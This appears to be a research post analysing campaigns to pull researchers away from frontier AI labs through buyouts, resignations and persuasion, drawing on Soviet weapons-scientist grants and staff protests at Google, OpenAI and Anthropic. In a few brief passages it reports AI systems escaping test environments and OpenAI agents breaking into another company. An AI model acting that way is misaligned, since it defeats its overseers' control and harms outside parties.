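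Lab researchers need less teaching than students. They know how to run experiments, and some have managed large teams. But they may know little about which safety problems matter or what others have already tried. If an experienced safety researcher can guide four newcomers, 100 newcomers will need 25 such researchers, each giving part of their time. Spreading the hiring over several years would make this easier but would slow the effect on the labs.

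Government institutes could hire some of the 100, but they have civil service pay scales, security checks and, for some posts, nationality rules. A researcher in the United States on a work visa may not qualify for the government job that would best use their knowledge.

Whether skills transfer depends on the job. Someone who builds software for training models can also build software for testing them, and would be useful almost immediately. Skill at judging which experiments should get 10,000 chips is of little use at an organisation that rents a few dozen. The critic of the forum plan described much of alignment as "preparadigmatic", meaning that researchers have not agreed on the main questions or how to tell when they have answered one. People who have spent years raising scores on well-defined tests may find that frustrating and return to the frontier labs.

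A buyout also attracts people who would have left frontier AI anyway. If 60 of the 100 are in that group, the fund gets only 40 extra departures for its $210 million a year, or more than $5 million a year for each. Low pay makes this worse, because the people who accept it were the closest to leaving. High pay has a different problem, since an engineer could join a lab partly to collect a buyout later. The fund could limit this by accepting only people hired before it announced the scheme.

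Myers and Tham (2023) conclude that the design of an ordinary science grant affects who applies more than how recipients do their research, which suggests that funders should focus mostly on choosing recipients. They also found that researchers would give up very little money to make a grant last longer. A fund that offers job security in place of a lab's pay may therefore struggle to recruit, although university researchers may value security differently from people at an AI company.

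### Western grants to Soviet weapons scientists

Governments have paid scientists to stay away from dangerous work before. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were left with little or no pay, and the West feared that other states would hire them. In 1992 Western governments and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave these scientists grants for civilian research. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* describes it as a consortium of the European Union and twelve countries, seven of them former Soviet republics.

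To find out whether such programmes worked, Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003 (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005). Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. About a fifth of the sample said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 percent among those with Western grants and 25 percent among the rest, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball.

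If the grants caused the whole difference, they changed the answers of 13 recipients in every 100, or about one in eight. They may have done less, because scientists who win Western grants probably have better contacts in the West and better prospects at home to begin with. The Center paid for the survey of its own programme, and Russia's nuclear ministry kept the survey's researchers out of its institutes, so the survey missed many of the people whom Western governments worried about most. It also measured only what scientists said they would consider, and considering work in a country such as North Korea is far from moving there. Schweitzer (2000) reports in *Swords into Market Shares* that few weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen.

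In the survey, scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western grants, a difference that money alone does not easily explain. Contact with Western colleagues, or the hope of more Western work, may have mattered as much as the money. For AI, that favours the forum plan's retreats and mentors over funding alone.

Ina Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) has better evidence on cause and effect, though for a different programme and different scientists. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 scientists doing basic research. Scientists qualified if they applied, had three publications in approved journals since 1988, and met a few other conditions. Ganguli compared scientists whose earliest qualifying paper came out in 1988 with similar scientists who just missed the cutoff because theirs came out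 in 1987.

The $500 grant raised the share of scientists still publishing in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50 percent. It also added nearly five publications per person between 1994 and 2002, from a base of three and a half. These effects are very large for a grant of that size, but their exact sizes are uncertain. Scientists just past the cutoff were only 15 percentage points more likely to hold a grant, so Ganguli had to scale up the differences between the two groups to estimate the grant's effect.

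The grants' effects also varied by place. Outside Moscow they kept people in science, but in Moscow, where there were other jobs and funders, they had no detectable effect on whether scientists stayed in the profession, though they did reduce emigration. In the published version, Ganguli (2017) concludes that grants can have large effects when funding is scarce relative to the number of able scientists, and notes that studies elsewhere had found negligible effects.

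AI researchers have more alternatives than the scientists Soros supported had in 1993. A year's pay for all 26,000 of those scientists cost $13 million, while a year's pay for the 100 researchers in the earlier example would cost $210 million. The grants also helped scientists continue work they had chosen, whereas an AI buyout would have to take researchers away from it. And the feared employers were poor, isolated states where most Russian scientists did not want to live, while AI researchers already work for the feared employers and have good colleagues and perks there. The precedent gives some reason to support researchers who have already quit or lost their jobs, since they might otherwise return to the labs.

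### Iran's nuclear scientists

lc's original comparison was with efforts to get Iranian scientists to defect. American intelligence agencies have tried this since at least the mid-2000s, but most of what happened is secret, and the few defections that became public had no visible effect on the nuclear programme. The best-known case is Shahram Amiri, a physicist who disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and turned up in the United States. American officials said the CIA had paid him about $5 million for information. Amiri said the CIA had kidnapped him. He went home in 2010, and Iran executed him in 2016.

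There is more evidence on what happens when a programme loses equipment and people by other means. In *Between A Nuclear Agreement and Active Containment*, written for an Israeli research institute, Zimmt and Hayman (2025) listed Iran's losses from the war of June 2025, including around 15,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and more than ten nuclear scientists whom Israel had killed. They judged that Iran still had extensive knowledge and could be within reach of a weapon again in one to two years if nobody interfered. In *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Berenji (2025) agreed that Iran knew enough to rebuild, and thought it might now be keener to do so. Both papers were written before the bombing of early 2026.

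Zimmt and Hayman thought that losing leading experts had significantly damaged Iran's expertise, and that their likely replacements might be less experienced. That fits the evidence on eminent scientists elsewhere. But a programme can recover from the loss of a few leaders if it has many trained people and a government determined to continue.

A frontier lab should recover from losing researchers more easily than Iran's nuclear program, because it can hire openly from its competitors, while Iran has to train most of its nuclear specialists in secret. A lab's former staff can also return more easily. Iran executed Amiri after he went back, but an AI researcher who tires of a safety job can rejoin a lab within weeks, probably for more money than before.

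## What have resignations and threats to resign achieved?

A threat to resign costs a campaign much less than a buyout, and it can change a company before anyone leaves. To judge whether a threat worked, we need to know what the staff demanded, how many of them left or threatened to, what the company did next, and what else could have caused that response. The table shows the first three for the best-known cases, but the fourth is harder to determine.

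| Case | What staff wanted | Who left or threatened to | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to work on Project Maven | About 4,000 signed a letter; about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Sam Altman back, the board out | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | Altman returned within five days |
| OpenAI, 2024 | More priority for safety, freedom to criticise | About half the safety-focused staff left | OpenAI dropped its gagging terms and closed a safety team |
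| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | No reliance on advertising | One | OpenAI kept the advertisements |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing specific | One | No visible change |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A joint slowdown or government action | One | Enormous publicity |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Safeguards like a nuclear plant's | One | OpenAI listed measures it was already taking |

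### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. When the wider staff found out in early 2018, about 4,000 signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

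The protest very probably caused this. Google had shown no sign of wanting to leave the project, and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The effect of the resignations is harder to judge, because more than 300 people had signed the letter for each one who quit, and academics and journalists were also criticising Google.

The Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main one. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. So the staff got most of what they wanted from Google for less than seven years, and the military still got its software. That is a success for an engineer who didn't want Google to do this work, but a similar result would be a failure for people who fear superintelligence, because they want to stop anyone from building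 it.

### The threat to join Microsoft

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter warning that they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered Altman a job and, according to the letter, had places for all the staff. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed. By that Wednesday, Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four had lost their seats.

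Microsoft and other investors were also pressing the board, but they could not overrule it, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. The staff, however, could leave the directors in charge of a company with no employees. Their threat was believable because they had little to lose by carrying it out. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and staying at OpenAI without Altman put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board also gave no detailed explanation for the firing. With a better explanation, or without Microsoft's offer, the directors might have held out, but it is hard to see how they would have lost so quickly without the staff's letter.

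Staff at a frontier lab therefore have real power, and they can use it for any cause. OpenAI's directors had said they were serving its mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to the staff's letter, the directors had even said that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A law firm that later reviewed the firing concluded that it did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development, so the staff were not taking a side on AI risk, but they would have had the same power if they had been. If executives ordered a long halt in training, capabilities researchers who wanted to keep working could send a similar letter, and a rival lab could offer them jobs, as Microsoft did.

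Carrying out the threat also would not have removed anyone from frontier AI, because the more than 700 staff would have gone on building the same kind of models at Microsoft.

### The departures of 2024

One complaint among the people who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 was about the company's priorities. When Jan Leike resigned in May, he wrote that safety had taken second place to products. Later that month OpenAI announced a board committee on safety and security, with Altman as a member, and said in the same announcement that it had begun training its next frontier model. The committee may have been a response to the departures, but it was not what Leike had asked for.

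The other complaint was about OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing employees from ever criticising the company and from revealing that they had promised not to. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April, refused, although he believed he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

The news site Vox described these terms in mid-May. Within about a day, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism or take back their vested equity.

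This is the clearest success for people who resigned over safety. Kokotajlo's refusal and former employees' willingness to talk to a journalist made the story possible, and nothing else that month gave OpenAI a reason to change its contracts. The demand was also unusually easy to meet, because OpenAI gave up almost nothing by dropping the terms and its research did not slow. Every current employee, whether or not they worried about AI, had an interest in being able to leave without losing shares they had earned.

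Since the change, people leaving OpenAI have been able to criticise the company without the same financial risk. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published a letter asking companies to protect staff who raise concerns. California's 2025 frontier AI law gave some lab employees legal protection for reporting catastrophic risks. Former insiders had shown legislators why employees might need that protection, though the law's sponsors also had other reasons to write it.

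### Hitzig, Sharma and Robinson

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in *The New York Times*. People tell the chatbot very private things, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they say. She suggested other ways to pay for the service. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements, which is unsurprising because she was a single researcher objecting to a major source of income.

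That same week Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led a team working on safeguards. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he warns that the world is in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI is only one. He also praises his colleagues and asks Anthropic for nothing. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) presents his complaint about constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" as being about the safety team, but Sharma was writing about the whole organisation and said he saw the same difficulty in himself and in society.

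He did have more specific concerns. A footnote mentions two internal documents, one on planning for high-risk situations and one on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. So even someone who leaves a lab and is free to criticise it may be unable to share the details that would let outsiders press for a specific change.

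Nothing suggests that Sharma's letter made Anthropic more cautious. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that the company removed one of its core safety commitments around the time of its dispute with the Pentagon that winter. Sharma was not campaigning, so it would be unfair to judge the letter as a failed campaign. He hadn't expected many people to read it, and after it spread he announced a period of silence.

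David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, was more specific when he quit in October. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI had prospered by trial and error, but that this was no longer good enough now that its AI had escaped its control during testing. He wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

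OpenAI also cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model in the week of Robinson's essay. Constantin says it did so because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests, so the cancellation doesn't clearly count as a success for resignations.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic received far more attention than all of these. Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate who had joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, one of its main models in 2024. He then moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He did pretraining research at both companies, so unlike Sharma and Robinson, he had been making models more powerful.

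He announced his departure in a thread on X, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that these fears were marketing, and said that many executives and senior researchers toned them down in public. He thought many OpenAI staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but they thought nobody else would behave responsibly and so felt obliged to reach superintelligence first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take.

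In the thread, Coxon was more hopeful about coordination. He thought warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American labs to agree on a pace. He did not think the world was on course to avoid a global race, and said that avoiding one might take costly steps, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should speak up now for different conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes this as a call for researchers to rethink their work.

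Coxon resigned on Tuesday, September 8, 2026, although reports disagree about the date. Nolan has him posting on a Monday, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) keeps him on Anthropic's staff until Wednesday, September 9. Most other reports, including those by Kaitlyn Huamani and the Associated Press and The Philadelphia Inquirer, say Tuesday. The timing of an OpenAI announcement also supports Tuesday. Coxon wrote that he had resigned "today", and according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he made his announcement on the day OpenAI revealed that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. Nolan puts OpenAI's briefing on a mathematical breakthrough on Tuesday.

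Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. This is a good answer to the suspicion that warnings about all-powerful AI are advertising, at least for Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI. In November, when Anthropic went public, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

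Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he called Anthropic's safety efforts sincere in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. He had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

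So he had no misconduct to report, unlike a typical whistleblower. He made a forecast based on what his colleagues feared and how they talked. A critic can fairly say that four months is a short time to judge a company. But the admission makes him more believable, since someone with a grudge would be unlikely to volunteer it. It also means that Anthropic could not have satisfied him by fixing a fault of its own, so his resignation could succeed only if several companies or a government acted.

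Two of Coxon's colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that people at the labs have these fears. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that more senior employees worried more. Their confirmation matters a good deal because Coxon's main factual claim was about what people at the labs believe, and both men were senior enough to know. But they did not support leaving. Both kept their jobs, and according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*, Hubinger thinks Anthropic is doing all it can. A company spokesperson replied to Coxon that Anthropic had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks.

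Coxon's thread had more than 100 million views by the next morning and over 115 million soon afterwards. One person can account for several views, but the figure is still extraordinary for a researcher whom hardly anyone had heard of. He had a Wikipedia article within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports a "freakout on Capitol Hill" and a frightened Sheryl Crow, and expresses surprise that something that was not news caused such a reaction.

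### Whether anyone followed him

No researcher appears to have said publicly that they left a lab because of Coxon's appeal. Shaya Zarkesh quit Anthropic about a month before the appeal, though his letter did not come out until November. Robinson left OpenAI less than four weeks after Coxon's thread, but he said he left because of OpenAI's lack of care. The three safety researchers who lost their jobs at OpenAI that autumn did not leave by choice.

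Some Anthropic employees may have quietly followed Coxon. If the company still loses about 11 percent of its staff a year, as its old retention figures imply, roughly 50 people leave in an ordinary month. Another ten could have resigned in September because of him without outsiders noticing. There was no mass departure, which would have been visible.

Coxon did not expect his resignation alone to slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. The evidence supports his view, since METR found later that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Coxon also told *Wired* that he might write independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency body. The field may therefore have lost a pretraining researcher for good, which is more encouraging for a campaign to press researchers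 to leave.

### The effect of the Hugging Face attack

Much of what people might credit to Coxon had begun before he spoke. The attack on Hugging Face, the escape of Anthropic's models from a test environment and the employee letter on slowing automated AI research were already public, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers all three. In the week before Coxon resigned, Altman told G20 officials that something would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted fast. On September 6, two days before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention.

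Coxon wanted nearly the same thing, and he reached far more people than Pachocki did, although Pachocki is far more powerful. Pachocki's post gave the press a policy position, while Coxon offered the story of a young man who had given up a fortune because he was afraid. Coxon also gave *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview before posting. When *Wired* asked why his warning had drawn so much attention after so many similar ones, he said it was basically timing and pointed to the recent escapes.

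Sharma's resignation offers a rough test of this. He left the same company seven months earlier, also warning of catastrophe, and his letter spread widely too, but no senator promised a bill the next day. The attack on Hugging Face happened in between and probably explains much of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because the two messages were very different. Sharma wrote about wisdom and poetry, while Coxon named two companies and told readers that the people building AI expected it might kill them.

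The political events of the following weeks are even harder to attribute to Coxon's resignation. Sanders had called for AI regulation before, and he had probably thought of his bill before Coxon resigned. By the end of September the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and by mid-October six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. But the White House was already working on a voluntary scheme for checking models before release when Coxon resigned, and Euro.cz lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies in the talks. Amodei had been calling for regulation to slow the industry since at least January.

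Coxon's most likely contribution was to make these efforts more urgent by telling a very large audience what insiders thought soon after the attack. That may have been worth much more than a pretraining researcher's work. Any such value came from publicity, so a tenth resignation with the same message would probably add far less than the first.

### Do companies give in because they fear losing staff?

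Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls the track record of pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort" that has gone into it. He thinks it has worked because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people.

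The pressure he describes includes objections from staff, who "sometimes" resign, as well as investigative journalism, expert criticism and advocacy. His claim could therefore be true even if resignations alone had achieved little.

One of his own examples illustrates the difference. In autumn 2026 critics discovered that Anthropic was privately circulating a draft federal law on AI. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary proved an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of what states require of AI companies. One clause was apparently meant to remove the states' own power to halt a dangerous model, but the leaked wording would have let them keep it. After fierce criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have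 handled it better, and the company promised to rewrite the part about the states. But the changes it described would only let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Anthropic did not promise that states would keep the power to halt a model, and Wiblin considers who holds that power the most important question in AI regulation. The critics got a real concession within weeks, though on the less important points, and no one is known to have threatened to resign.

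Companies do fear losing staff, though, as OpenAI's retention bonuses and quicker vesting in 2025 showed. But these measures also weaken the argument, because a company that fears departures can often pay people to stay, which may be cheaper than changing what it does.

Whether a company gives in should depend on what the demand would cost it. Giving up the Maven contract early cost Google little, since its share was reportedly about $9 million at first. If replacing an engineer costs $300,000, 30 resignations would have cost Google as much as that share. About a dozen people had already left, and 18 more would have been fewer than one in 200 of those who signed the letter. Google's sales staff hoped the work would eventually bring in $250 million, and more than 800 engineers would have had to leave to match that.

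Google responded differently in 2024, when staff held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government worth $1.2 billion to Google and Amazon together. Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract. The size of the contract may partly explain this response, but the job market for engineers was also weaker by then.

Halting frontier training would cost a company far more than any demand that companies have met in these cases. If a month's halt costs a lab $1 billion and losing a leading researcher costs it $10 million, about 100 leading researchers would have to threaten to leave before agreeing to the halt made financial sense. The lab could instead offer each of them $2 million to stay, for a total of $200 million. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is plausible.

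Researchers who fear extinction have an advantage in such a dispute because money may not change their minds. Coxon left two months before his first shares vested. A manager facing 100 people like him could not keep them with bonuses. So Wiblin's mechanism could work for large demands too, if enough hard-to-replace researchers cared more about the danger than about their pay and threatened to resign together. OpenAI's staff did act together in 2023, but their demand also served their financial interests.

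### Failures that nobody counts

Famous cases make pressure look more effective than it is, because people remember protests that changed something and forget most of those that didn't. For example, if staff made 50 attempts to change their companies and ten succeeded, the success rate would be a fifth. But if journalists reported eight of the successes and only four of the failures, a reader would see 12 cases and conclude that pressure works two-thirds of the time.

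Some failed attempts to change a lab go unrecorded. A researcher might ask for more safety testing, be refused, and take a job elsewhere without telling anyone why. OpenAI's exit agreements made this silence more likely before May 2024, so nobody can know how many people had left over safety by then without achieving anything.

Successes can also go unreported. A manager who learns that a valuable researcher is about to resign over a planned release may delay the release, and neither has any reason to tell a journalist. Private threats may work better than public ones, because the company can give in without seeming weak. Threats to resign could therefore have worked more often than the famous cases suggest, although outsiders have no way to tell how often.

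A campaign could improve its own part of the record by writing down each demand, and how many people were ready to leave over it, before it knows the answer. It could later publish the refusals as well as the concessions. The demands would have to be specific, because almost anything a lab does afterwards can count as "taking safety more seriously". It would be clear, for example, whether a lab had met a demand to give METR access to its unreleased models by a certain date.

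## Does pressure turn researchers against AI safety advocates?

Researchers who threaten to resign over the danger of AI have to believe in that danger, and somebody usually has to persuade them of it. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thought lc's plan could easily make persuasion harder. In a comment on the 2022 post, he imagined a campaigner saying "Screw you for hastening the apocalypse" to a capabilities researcher, who tells the campaigner to go away. If someone else later brought a better argument, the researcher would dismiss it as the stupid one they had already heard.

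Byrnes did not object to the goal of getting top researchers to stop. He said he might wish for it if he had a magic wand, at least until safety research had made more progress. In practice, he wanted safety advocates to treat these researchers as future allies, explain the problem well and keep working on more rigorous arguments. He pointed out that some reasonable people had gone through all the arguments and still put the chance of catastrophe below 10 percent. He also thought a movement built around sabotaging enemies would attract the wrong recruits.

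Other commenters worried about the effect on people the campaigner never meets. One argued that making every AI researcher even slightly more defensive could stop the idea from catching on. Another expected that campaigners using a script would teach researchers that everyone around them was in an ideological power struggle, which would make it reasonable to ignore them.

Byrnes made an exception for people who already accept the risk. He said someone can be more direct with them, and thought this was probably why lc's conversation at EleutherAI had gone well. lc agreed and gave this as the reason for taking that approach. Another commenter suggested that people get really angry only at ideas they think might be true, so anger from people at DeepMind would be a sign of progress. This is less convincing, because people also get angry when a stranger accuses them of killing everyone.

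lc's post had dismissed a similar worry about Iran, on the grounds that discouraging people usually does discourage them. A commenter replied that the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who makes forecasts with game theory, had predicted that sanctions would destroy the opposition to nuclear weapons inside Iran. At a lab, the equivalent would be worried employees losing their colleagues' trust each time outsiders attack the company.

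### The cost of being polite

Some readers thought Byrnes was defending the habit that had kept people from trying lc's strategy. One complained that effective altruists, afraid of making powerful enemies, tolerate the people responsible for the status quo. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists as one community whose members go to the same parties. He said AI safety worked like this in 2022, when two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. That closeness gives safety advocates many chances to persuade capabilities researchers, but also makes it awkward to tell them their work should stop.

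In a forum debate about who started the conflict between safety advocates and the AI industry, Levine argued that blaming the advocates assumes "unfettered industry is the natural order of things". That is a fair answer to anyone who calls all criticism aggression, but a campaigner can be justified in criticising a lab and still alienate the people whose help they need.

One commenter on lc's post had argued for years against pressing researchers before changing sides. The original argument compared AI to climate change. Governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists overwhelmingly agree about the harm, and they would struggle far more if the only acknowledged experts were oil company engineers. The commenter thought AI was in roughly that position, and so had wanted to win over people in the industry and avoid calling for bans, at least for a while.

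Then the commenter's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left much less time to win people over. The commenter also stopped expecting alarming demonstrations to make a slowdown easier as AGI approached. The earlier expectation gained some support in 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown after the attack on Hugging Face.

Whether an accusation does more harm than good depends partly on how much time there is for persuasion. Suppose an accusation makes 2 percent of the researchers who hear it leave and another 20 percent stop listening, and that patient argument over several years would have persuaded 5 percent of any group to leave. The campaign then loses 5 percent of that 20 percent, or 1 percent of the original audience, which is less than the 2 percent it gains. If each person who stops listening also puts off two colleagues, the loss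 rises to 3 percent and the accusation does more harm than good. But if there is only time for a fifth of the patient persuasion, that 3 percent falls to 0.6 percent, and the accusation again gains more people than it loses.

These percentages are invented, and they probably overstate how effective the accusation is. People who leave after one harsh conversation are likely the ones a patient campaigner would have persuaded anyway, so the accusation may only make them leave sooner.

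### The unilateralist's curse

The commenter who changed sides still wanted a well-coordinated group to plan any such campaign, because of the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper of that name. The curse arises when several people share a goal and any one of them can take an action that affects them all. If each acts on their own judgement, the action goes ahead if the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, so it happens too often, even when everyone is sensible and well-meaning.

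Suppose that publicly shaming lab staff would do more harm than good, and that each of ten safety groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent.

With 20 groups, the chance of a mistaken campaign is 88 percent. If the ten groups voted and followed the majority, it would be well below one in a thousand. But their mistakes would not be independent, because the groups read the same forums and know the same people. That weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes a vote less reliable.

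Requiring everyone to agree has the opposite problem. If the campaign is a good idea and each group has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, at least one of the ten will block it 65 percent of the time. Several readers said that lc's subject felt almost taboo, which may be a sign of an informal veto within the community.

The unilateralist's curse matters most when one group's mistake harms others. A clumsy private conversation mainly damages one relationship, and a job offer that goes badly may not damage any. But a group that sends an angry message to everyone at DeepMind risks the goodwill that every other safety group depends on, so it should consult them first. Researchers deciding whether to resign quietly have much less reason to ask permission.

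### What happens when someone talks to AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid. Gates also asked about the claim that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. People who rejected these arguments often expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it in testing.

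Five or six months after the interview, 51 percent said it had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. About 95 percent replied to the follow-up, so probably few were badly offended. This is the best evidence for Byrnes's approach, since it shows that a long, friendly conversation can change some AI researchers' minds.

Gates's interviews are much weaker evidence about staff at frontier labs. About two-thirds of the people Gates spoke to worked only in universities, and 38 were PhD students. The researchers also judged for themselves how the conversations had affected them, and there was no comparison group that talked to Gates about something else. Gates skipped some questions with people who seemed frustrated or thought AGI would never come, which makes some of the other figures too favourable. For example, 13 of the 55 people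 who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested, but Gates was less likely to ask the sceptics. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter, in which some lab researchers hear an accusation, others hear a friendly argument, and both groups later hear the same new evidence.

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns also tested written and recorded arguments on 28 researchers who had published at major conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each piece, and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers, and rated a blog series by Jacob Steinhardt highest. They rated long essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which effective altruists admire, lowest. The researchers complained about philosophy, speculation and appeals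 to fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

Readers of the study noted that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction, so the researchers may have ranked it highly because it contains little they could object to. Somebody could enjoy the whole series without changing anything about their career. Another reader suspected that the researchers were partly rating the authors' standing in the field, and suggested repeating the test with the names swapped. The study included only 28 people, too few to settle either question.

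A campaigner today has much more of the evidence these researchers wanted. In 2022 the case that people could lose control of AI rested mostly on argument. Now a campaigner can give a sceptical engineer METR's account of how OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

Many AI experts still don't know the basic arguments about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent of 111 experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Explaining the ideas might change their minds, or it may be that people who find the subject silly don't read about it.

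Extinction is also not what most worries AI researchers in general. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, whose answers did not show a field fixated on existential risk. Some researchers resent the subject. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part in an earlier survey on extinction, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such vague ideas were a "smokescreen" that drew attention away from more urgent problems. A campaigner who opens with extinction may alienate someone like van Erven even without accusing him of anything.

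### Agreeing about the risk and staying in the job

Frontier lab staff are a different audience, and many need little persuading that the danger is real. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers.

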